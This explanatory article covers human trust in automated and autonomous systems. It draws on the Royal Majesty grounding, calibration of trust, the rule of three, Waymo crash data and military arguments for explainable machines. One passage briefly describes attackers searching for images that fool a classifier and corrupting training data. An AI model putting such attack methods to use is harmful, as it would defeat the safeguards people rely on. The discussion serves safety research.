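# Trust in autonomous systems: why people rely on machines, ignore them or refuse them

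## What it means to trust or ignore an autonomous system

Trust in autonomous systems is a subject in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers mainly ask why people let some machines act for them, why they ignore or switch off others, and when they are right to do so. Ergonomists have worked on these questions since the 1980s, and they now study cars, robots and AI agents as well as cockpits and control rooms. Two kinds of failure motivate most of the work. People rely on a machine that is unfit for the job, or they reject one that would have helped them. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 is a standard example of misplaced reliance.

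### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, in clear weather and a calm sea. Its officers believed they were in the shipping lanes, which were some 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The primary account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), which reconstructs the voyage from logs and testimony.

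The ship took its position from a GPS receiver, accurate to within 100 metres when it had satellite signals. An autopilot used that position to hold the ship to a track the navigator had programmed, correcting for wind and current. The antenna cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked. At 12:52, about 50 minutes after the ship left port, the cable had pulled far enough out of its connector for the receiver to lose the satellite signal. The signal came back at 13:09 and failed for good less than three minutes later.

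The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as it was designed to do. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position by starting from the last known point and adding the distance and direction travelled since, as measured by the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. It doesn't account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind averaging about 16 knots was pushing the *Royal Majesty* sideways. The NTSB calculated that the wind-driven current alone could have moved the ship about 8 miles in 24 hours, and the wind on its tall superstructure added to the drift.

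The signs of the change were all easy to miss. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second. It displayed the letters SOL and DR (for "solution" and "dead reckoning"), much smaller than the normal status information, on a screen three inches high in the chart room behind the bridge. It also flagged its data as invalid, but another company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that flag. The installer had not connected the receiver's switch for a loud external alarm. The display on the main console, where the officer on watch sat, did not change. On the last evening, the radar map still showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track.

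The officers had an alarm for bad position data, and they had come to depend on it. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. On earlier voyages, when the signal dropped out for a few minutes, the alarm had usually gone off and the map had jumped about the screen. This time the GPS receiver and the autopilot were computing position from the same speed log and gyrocompass, so their estimates agreed almost perfectly all the way to the shoal and the alarm stayed silent.

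The crew's manual checks had the same flaw, because the officers took the coordinates for the hourly chart plots the master required from the GPS receiver. The ship also had an independent radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, which showed the true position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking them deliberately. The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero metres.

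On the last evening the officers were "sailing the map display", as the NTSB put it, and did not act on evidence around them that the ship was off course. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy, but he assumed it was the right one. It was probably a buoy that marks a wreck well to the west. The second officer, on the following watch, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

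The ship had been without reliable satellite positions for about 33½ hours, according to the NTSB's clock times. The agency itself wrote "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since the ship left the pier. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, gives 24 hours.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance as a cause, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. It also gave a less blameworthy reason for the overreliance. The GPS had worked well for years, and the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. Their trust was based on a good record, but that record was no longer relevant after 12:52 on 9 June.

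### Automated and autonomous machines

Strictly speaking, the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge was automated, not autonomous. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, distinguishes the two by whether the system can choose what to do. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and select among them to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. People delegate the decision to it, within boundaries they have set. The board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities. Its definition covers software that plans or advises as well as vehicles and robots.

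On the *Royal Majesty*, a person had entered the track and the receiver changed mode by a fixed rule, so an officer with the manuals could in principle have worked out beforehand what the equipment would do if the antenna cable came loose. Nobody can work out in advance everything a machine will do if it makes its own plans, still less what one will do if it keeps learning in service. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. If they are right, trust should matter more as machines become more autonomous.

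Older studies do not always distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. Lee and See, for example, use "automation" for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes many autonomous systems. A finding about a fixed-rule controller may not hold for a machine that chooses its actions, so it is worth checking which kind of system an experiment used.

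A person's trust in a machine also differs from the machine's trustworthiness, which consists of the properties, such as competence and reliability, that warrant trust. Either can change without the other. For example, a detailed map display can make officers more confident in a position without making the position more accurate. The Defense Science Board wants designers to build trustworthy systems and to give people a straightforward way to tell whether a system in use is still inside its "envelope of competence". The *Royal Majesty*'s bridge failed the second requirement most plainly, because dead reckoning is a reasonable fallback for a receiver that has lost its satellites only if somebody knows it is in use.

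### Attitude, willingness and reliance

Researchers commonly define trust in two ways. Lee and See define it as an attitude: the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other.

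Lee and See relate the two definitions through a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an officer on the *Royal Majesty* believes that the GPS has been accurate for three years. His attitude is that it will help bring the ship safely to Boston, so he intends to navigate by the map display during his watch. He then leaves the autopilot engaged and plots his fixes from the GPS. Trust as Lee and See define it is the officer's attitude, trust as Mayer and colleagues define it is closer to his intention, and reliance is his behaviour.

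People's attitude to a system often doesn't match their behaviour. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but stays on her usual road instead of relying on it. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. A driver at night in a foreign city, with no map and no knowledge of the language, might follow his navigation system's next instruction even though it has already sent him the wrong way twice.

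An experimenter who counts how often operators switch on an automatic controller is measuring reliance, which can differ from trust. An operator who trusts the controller may still leave it off because she is too busy to set it up, or because setting it up is more trouble than the task. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine among the factors that affect whether people use a machine they trust. Questionnaires record attitudes, but people can report an attitude that they never act on.

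Wisniewski and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, think the two definitions fit together. In their model, a person weighs how trustworthy the machine seems against what they expect to happen without it, then decides whether to accept vulnerability. This explains both drivers' choices, because the one in rush hour can fall back on a familiar road and the one in the foreign city has no alternative. Both definitions are still in use. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) sets them side by side and uses a questionnaire based on Mayer and colleagues' definition. For machines, it is more useful to define trust as an attitude, because "reliance" can then refer to the behaviour, and the two can differ.

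### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well differences in a person's trust reflect differences in capability; it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or to a particular time.

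In an invented example, a company photographs its power lines from a drone, and a software aid judges whether each insulator in the pictures is cracked. The aid does well in clear light and badly in fog. Three inspectors each estimate how many judgements out of 100 it will get right.

| Conditions | Aid's correct judgements per 100 | Ana expects | Ben expects | Carla expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
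| Clear light | 95 | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| Dusk | 80 | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Fog | 60 | 60 | 76 | 40 |

Ana's trust is calibrated in every condition. Ben's trust varies by only 4 points, while the aid's performance varies by 35. This poor resolution leads him to undertrust the aid in clear light and overtrust it in fog. He would still look calibrated if he were asked only about his overall trust, because his average of 78 almost exactly matches the aid's. Carla's trust varies by the full 35 points, so her resolution is as good as Ana's, but her trust is 20 points too low in every condition.

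Suppose that each inspector, working alone, judges 70 insulators out of 100 correctly in any weather, and that all mistakes are equally serious. An inspector should then use the aid in clear light and at dusk and ignore it in fog. Ana does so if she knows her own accuracy. Poor calibration does harm when it changes this decision, as it does for Ben and Carla. Ben expects 76 correct judgements from the aid in fog, so he uses it and gets 60, ten fewer than he would have got alone. Carla expects 60 from it at dusk, so she works alone and gets 70 instead of the 80 she would have got with the aid. In clear light she still undertrusts it by 20 points, but this does no harm because she expects 75 correct judgements, which is enough to make her use it.

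Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. If Ana wrongly thinks that she gets 85 right on her own, she will turn the aid down at dusk even though her trust in it is correct. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore object to defining appropriate trust by the machine's trustworthiness alone. A person can judge the machine accurately and still choose badly because they misjudge the alternative or treat risk differently. The objection seems right, so a study of whether people rely on a machine sensibly has to establish how well they would do without it.

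If the aid also estimates repair costs but gets them right only half the time, an inspector whose trust has high functional specificity will trust it about cracks in clear light and doubt its cost estimates. An inspector whose trust has low functional specificity will trust the whole product equally. If dirt gets on the drone's lens at two in the afternoon and accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent, an inspector whose trust has high temporal specificity will soon trust the aid less. With low temporal specificity, trust will stay near 95 percent, the level that the past month has justified.

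The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers clearly had low temporal specificity. It was appropriate during three years of GPS navigation but did not change when the signal was lost. Functional specificity was also low, because the officers treated the map, the hourly fixes and the alarm as checks on one another, though none was independent of the others.

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires measuring both the person's trust and the machine's performance, but studies sometimes measure only trust. Beltrão and colleagues argue that designers should aim to match trust to the system rather than raise it as far as possible. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about payment by biometric identification, after a short video on each, and suggest treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That answer is a sensible reason to look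 closer, but it cannot establish overtrust, because complete trust is nearly calibrated when a system almost never fails, and even moderate trust may be far too high for a poor one.

### Misuse and disuse

Putting high or low trust together with high or low reliability gives four combinations.

| | Machine reliable for the task | Machine unreliable for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Calibrated trust: people rely on the machine and benefit | Overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse |
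| **Low trust** | Undertrust, which tends to lead to disuse | Calibrated trust: people do without the machine, and are right to |

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 classified the ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can appear as a failure to monitor the machine or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a machine that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley commonly trace disuse to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the real danger was. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says that research on automated aids frequently finds both errors.

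Three of the four combinations occurred on the *Royal Majesty*, with much the same crew and equipment. On ordinary voyages the officers trusted a reliable GPS receiver. When the signal broke up and the map began to jump, they switched the autopilot to a mode that held a compass course and waited for the GPS to recover. This was low trust in an unreliable machine, and it was correct. On 9 and 10 June they trusted the receiver as much as ever while it was unfit to navigate by, which was misuse. It is hard to explain by a general inclination to believe machines why people who could withdraw their trust within minutes on one voyage failed to do so for a day and a half on another. The visible difference was that the alarm sounded and the map jumped on the earlier occasions.

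Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought. Such cases attract less attention than ship groundings because they result only in somewhat lower output than was possible, with no wreckage or official inquiry.

The table simplifies in two ways. Reliance is often partial, as when an operator hands over one function and keeps another, or lets the machine act but checks every tenth result. Overtrust also tends to lead to misuse but does not always, because the attitude does harm only if the person acts on it. Time pressure or a rule from management can produce misuse without any overtrust.

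Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The unconnected alarm and the tiny letters in the chart room come close to this description. People can't adjust their trust when a machine gives them no usable sign that its capability has dropped, so the remedy lies at least partly with whoever designed and installed it.

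There are four competing views on what trust in a machine should be based on. The first is that it should rest on a record of doing the task well and consistently across the conditions the machine will face. The second is that the machine must also explain what it is doing and detect when it is near its limits. The third is that people trust machines through the habits they have formed in trusting one another, so a machine's reputation, manner and apparent intentions matter as well as its record. The fourth is that trust in the full sense belongs only between people, and that a machine is just something to rely on or not.

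## The view that proven performance is enough

The simplest view of trust in machines is that a good record is enough. If a machine has done a task well, often, and under the conditions in which people will use it, they are right to trust it and don't need to understand how it works. An explanation may help engineers repair the machine, but it adds little to a good record and cannot make up for a bad one. This is a claim about what trust should rest on. Experimenters have studied the separate question of whether people's trust actually follows performance.

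In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, expressed this view by asking, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" A passenger can't inspect the driver's brain and would learn little from his account of how he steers. She gets in because taxi drivers nearly always deliver people safely. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a book on autonomy for the US Air Force, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) quote the remark and reply in a footnote that the driver's reasoning starts to matter when he takes you to the wrong airport and you are late for a flight. They argue that in many applications people mainly need to understand a decision and be able to correct it, even if the result is somewhat less than optimal.

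A defender of the view can reply that a trip to the wrong airport is a failure and belongs in the driver's record. A driver who often made such mistakes would have a bad record, and nobody would need to ask him for reasons. The remaining disagreement is about errors that are too rare to spoil the record but that the passenger could have caught by asking where they were going.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

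The philosopher Alex London made a fuller case for the view in 2019. Critics of machine learning in hospitals say that doctors should not act on recommendations that nobody can explain. London replies that doctors routinely do this. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They justified prescribing both drugs by the benefit to patients.

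London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group, and the trial was stopped early. Theories of disease also motivate drug development, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London argues that when causes are so poorly understood, careful testing is a better basis for action than a plausible explanation, and that preferring simpler but less accurate systems will leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

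Critics of opaque systems often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in great danger. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

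London replies that the network accurately predicted who would die given the usual care, a question its data could settle. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care, because nobody had tested it on that. London would restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular condition. This is a good rule, but the example shows how hard it can be to follow. A further test on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the network's predictions about asthma. Somebody could see the danger only by knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients or by looking at what the model had learned.

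### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the view a philosophical foundation in their work on computer simulation in science. They borrow the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "epistemically opaque" to describe large simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow and check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could not justifiably believe the results of most simulations.

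Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is likewise justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable and so gives trustworthy results most of the time.

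Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its output with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. For example, two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other following movement between regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional model put the share of people infected 5 to 10 percent higher. The agreement is a reason to trust the timing more than the size.
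- **A history of successes and failures.** This covers the techniques that went into the program as well as the program itself.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and decide what range of results is credible. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself.

A track record is therefore only one of the four. This matters because somebody must decide whether to allow a new system into use before it has a track record.

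Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can trace the calculation. They also question what explanations would add. Suppose one program classifies moles and a second shows how the first relates their size, shape and colour to a diagnosis. The doctor can't check the second program's workings either, so she needs a reason to trust it too.

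This is a strong argument against treating such a display as proof, but it does not show that displays are useless, because researchers can test their reliability just as they test the system's. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

They also argue that a good record justifies believing a machine's output but doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might not become ill. Both want to keep the baby safe and may believe the prediction, but they weigh the risks differently.

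### Proficiency and dependability

A good record involves more than a high average score. Zacharias and colleagues draw six attributes from Lee and See's review and say that people trust a system more when it appears to have them. The last column of the table applies each attribute to a hypothetical driverless taxi.

| Attribute | Meaning | The taxi lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The system is good at its task, and people use it as intended | it often misjudges gaps in traffic |
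| Dependability | The system works reliably, without surprises, and has a good history | it usually drives well but now and then stops in a junction for no visible reason |
| Integrity | Nothing in the system has failed and nobody has tampered with it | dirt covers a camera or an intruder has altered the software |
| Predictability | The operator has a good mental model of what the system will do | the person supervising it can't tell when it will pull out |
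| Timeliness | The system can answer at any moment, and answers better with more time | it has no safe manoeuvre ready while it works out the best one |
| Uncertainty reduction | The system leaves people less unsure than they were | its estimated arrival time changes so much that the passenger learns nothing from it |

Zacharias and colleagues say that all six are closely related to proficiency. They do not think proficiency is enough for trust, but most of the list fits the view that it is. Predictability fits least well, because it depends partly on what the operator knows. A person who has to take over the controls of the taxi needs a mental model of it, though a passenger may not.

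A proficient system can still be undependable. Suppose one airport shuttle always takes 40 minutes. Another takes 30 minutes on 95 trips out of 100 and 100 minutes on the other five, with no warning of which trips will be slow. The second shuttle is faster on average, at 33.5 minutes, but a traveller who allows 50 minutes will miss one flight in twenty with it and none with the first. An average does not show this difference, so a useful record has to include how much the results vary and how bad the worst ones are.

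Integrity can also fail while a system's past performance looks excellent. Zacharias and colleagues describe a DC-10 airliner that touched down about halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, some 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew had apparently stopped monitoring the airspeed. Another DC-10 crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, mainly because somebody had entered incorrect navigation data into a ground computer and the crew had then loaded it into the aircraft. The navigation system followed the route it was given, as it had on earlier flights, so a record of accurate flying could not have revealed that the route was wrong.

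### How much a clean record proves

If a machine has never failed, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. A simple calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose that a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

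(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on a machine's failure rate is about 3 percent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher than 0.3 percent, the machine would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without failing. The true rate may be far lower, but that cannot be established from the record alone. Even after 1,000 clean trials, an office that uses the machine 100 times a day could still see a failure every three or four days. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

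The rule depends on the trials being independent and typical of future use. A thousand photographs of one power line on one clear afternoon are not a thousand independent tests of the aid for finding cracked insulators. If the aid works poorly in low sun, or on a type of insulator found only on another line, none of the photographs will show it.

When disasters are rare, this method requires a very long record without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to road deaths, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 3/*n* to fall to that level, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Even then, the record would show only that the cars were probably no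 worse than human drivers. Showing by the same method that they caused at most half as many deaths per mile would take 550 million miles without a death.

Developers can't collect that much evidence before they put cars on the road. If a track record were the only acceptable basis for trust, no developer could justify starting. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its system is ready.

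### The safety record of driverless cars

Since Kalra and Paddock wrote, Waymo has driven about as far as their calculation required. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury and 82 percent fewer causing any reported injury, whoever was at fault. By the end of June, the total had reached 271 million miles and the cars were in 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

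These percentages rest on small numbers of serious crashes. Waymo says the 94 percent reduction for the period to March amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 50 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. Luck could explain only a little of this difference, because if the cars' true rate were more than about 16 percent of the human rate, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing 3 or fewer crashes. The improvement is large if the human benchmark is right.

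The evidence from deaths alone is weaker. Even if there had been no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor comparison for taxis that work mainly in cities. It is reasonable to expect cars with so few serious crashes to cause fewer deaths too, but this expectation depends on knowledge of how fatal crashes happen as well as on the count of deaths.

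Waymo's figures come from the company itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, carried out an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared the company's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive). Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance, so chance can't explain the gap.

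The results varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, based on a small sample. A passenger in San Francisco who relied on the overall figure of 68 percent would overestimate Waymo's advantage there.

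Infobae also reports that some critics object to comparing new cars with expensive sensors to an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the results may show the value of automatic emergency braking more than the quality of the driving software. How much this objection matters depends on the alternative to a Waymo. A person choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi cares about the difference in safety, whatever produces it, but someone whose alternative is a careful driver in a new car with automatic braking has less reason to rely on the published figures. Infobae also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who objects that aggregate safety figures can draw attention away from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Such events affect how dependable the cars are, even when nobody is hurt.

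The available evidence gives people good reason to trust these cars on the kind of streets where they have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The record gives much less reason to trust them anywhere else, or to trust another company's cars.

### When conditions change

The main objection to the performance view is that a machine's record supports trust only while conditions resemble those in which it performed well. On the *Royal Majesty*, conditions changed by accident, and the machine's good record was no longer relevant.

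An adversary can make a system's track record irrelevant. The rule of three assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as past ones. An image classifier might fail on only one picture in 10,000 in ordinary use, but an attacker who can try many pictures needs to find only one that fools it, and can then reuse it. The failure rate under attack may be close to 100 percent, even though the rate measured in testing was accurate for ordinary use. Zacharias and colleagues warn that adversaries can also corrupt a learning system's training data, so that the fault is present before testing begins. They expect trust to be harder to justify in military use than in a warehouse, because an enemy is looking for weaknesses and a failure may kill people.

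A new setting can have a similar effect without hostile intent. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán and Formanek also list transferring a successful method to a completely different field as a source of unreliability. The comparison with medicines supports London's case less well here. Patients in the clinic may differ from those in a trial, but the drug stays the same, whereas a hospital's software may change along with its patients, equipment and record-keeping.

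Strictly speaking, a new version of the software has no safety record. Waymo's fleet covered about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or roughly 4 million a week. At that rate, if the count restarted after an update, the cars would need about 16 months without a death to show again that they were probably no worse than the national average. If Waymo updated the software every few months, no version would be in use long enough to show this.

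Defenders of the view reply that testing can continue after a machine goes into service. London wants hospitals to audit each system and reassess its accuracy as clinical practice changes. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues report in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that several researchers favour verifying a learning system throughout its life over certifying it once at the start. Simulation can supply some of the evidence before an update reaches the road. Zacharias and colleagues cite a 2018 account in which Waymo was simulating up to 25,000 virtual cars driving 8 million miles a day. However, such tests can cover only situations that somebody has thought to simulate or that the simulator can generate.

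Monitoring works well for failures that are fairly common. At 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo's fleet would have about 20 such crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 40, and the company could see the problem within a month. Serious crashes are rarer, but human drivers would have about three in 13 million miles, which the fleet covers in under four weeks. A month without one would therefore be moderate evidence that the new version was still no worse than people. Deaths are too rare for monitoring to help quickly. Monitoring also reveals a fault only after it has begun to cause failures, which may be too late if the first failure is a catastrophe or a planned attack. Some engineers therefore want machines to detect unfamiliar conditions for themselves.

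Outsiders can monitor a system only if they have the data. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, but they don't have to disclose how far the vehicles have driven, according to ConsumerAffairs. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also had to sort through 736 crash reports, and judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about 22 percent of them. According to Infobae, David Harkey, the institute's president, said that the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

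Continued testing answers much of the objection, but engineers still need to understand the machine. No company restarts its test record from zero after every small correction, and it would be unreasonable to ask for that. Engineers carry most of the old record over to the new version because they think the change doesn't affect the important parts of the driving. To defend that judgement, they have to know something about how the system works.

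## The view that a machine must also explain itself and know its limits

On a more demanding view, users as well as engineers need some understanding of a machine, so the machine must explain its decisions and report when it is near its limits. The fullest case for this view is in two US military studies. The Defense Science Board (2016) devoted a chapter of its study to trust, and Zacharias and colleagues (2019) developed the argument for the Air Force.

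Both start from a contrast with warehouses. A warehouse robot does a safe, repetitive task in a building that its owner has laid out to suit it, and the owner can leave the hard parts to people. The Board points out that armed forces often have neither advantage and also face an enemy.

Failure also costs more in war. Zacharias and colleagues put this in terms of expected loss, the chance of failure multiplied by its cost. If a forklift drops one pallet in 1,000 and each dropped pallet costs $200, the expected loss is 20 cents per pallet. If an air force loses $20 million aircraft at the same rate, one flight in 1,000, the expected loss is $20,000 per flight.

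By itself, this calculation supports only a demand for a lower failure rate, which defenders of the performance view would accept. The case for explanation also depends on the premise that nobody can measure the failure rate in advance, because the enemy will change the conditions. An operator then has to judge during the mission whether she should still rely on the machine, and she can't do so from its record on the test range.

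The two studies also make a psychological claim, that users will not accept a machine for its proficiency alone. The Board predicts that without trust the armed forces will adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions they cannot perform otherwise.

### The barriers to trust

Each study lists six barriers to trust, and five of them appear on both lists. The Board adds that some systems keep learning after their tests. Zacharias and colleagues listed only the five shared barriers in a 2016 briefing and later added a lack of shared training.

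The first shared barrier is that a machine may reason in a way no person would, often using sensors unlike human senses. Its user then can't use her experience of people to predict when it will make mistakes. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on military AI, gives the example of an image classifier that mistook a turtle for a gun after changes to the picture too small for the human eye to see. A human lookout also makes mistakes, but mostly in fog or at a distance, where a supervisor would expect them.

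Many machines also can't explain or trace their decisions. If a machine can't show which data and assumptions it used, nobody can check them, and users may fill the gap with guesses. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Its opacity led people to trust it too much. Zacharias and colleagues say it fooled many of its "patients", and they use it to show how people credit an opaque system with abilities it lacks.

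A machine may also lack information about its own state or its surroundings, and so keep operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A briefing by Zacharias and colleagues describes a DC-10 airliner whose crew set the autopilot to climb at a constant rate. As the aircraft gained height, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain that rate until the aircraft stalled. It fell more than 10,000 feet before the crew regained control. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had trouble interpreting its surroundings. According to Konaev and colleagues, its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but performed poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by walking beside a bicycle.

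People and machines can also pursue different goals without either detecting the conflict. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, describes how this happened on 26 April 1994, when a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the mode stayed on. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the approach path and also switched on the autopilot, which began to fly the go-around.

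For about 30 seconds the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevator, a control surface on the tail, while the autopilot raised it with the stabiliser, which has about three times the elevator's area. When the autopilot disengaged, the stabiliser stayed at its nose-up limit, and the elevator could not overcome it. The captain took over without knowing this and soon tried to climb away. The extra thrust pitched the nose up to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* describes the crash as a conflict in goals between the crew and the automatic flight system.

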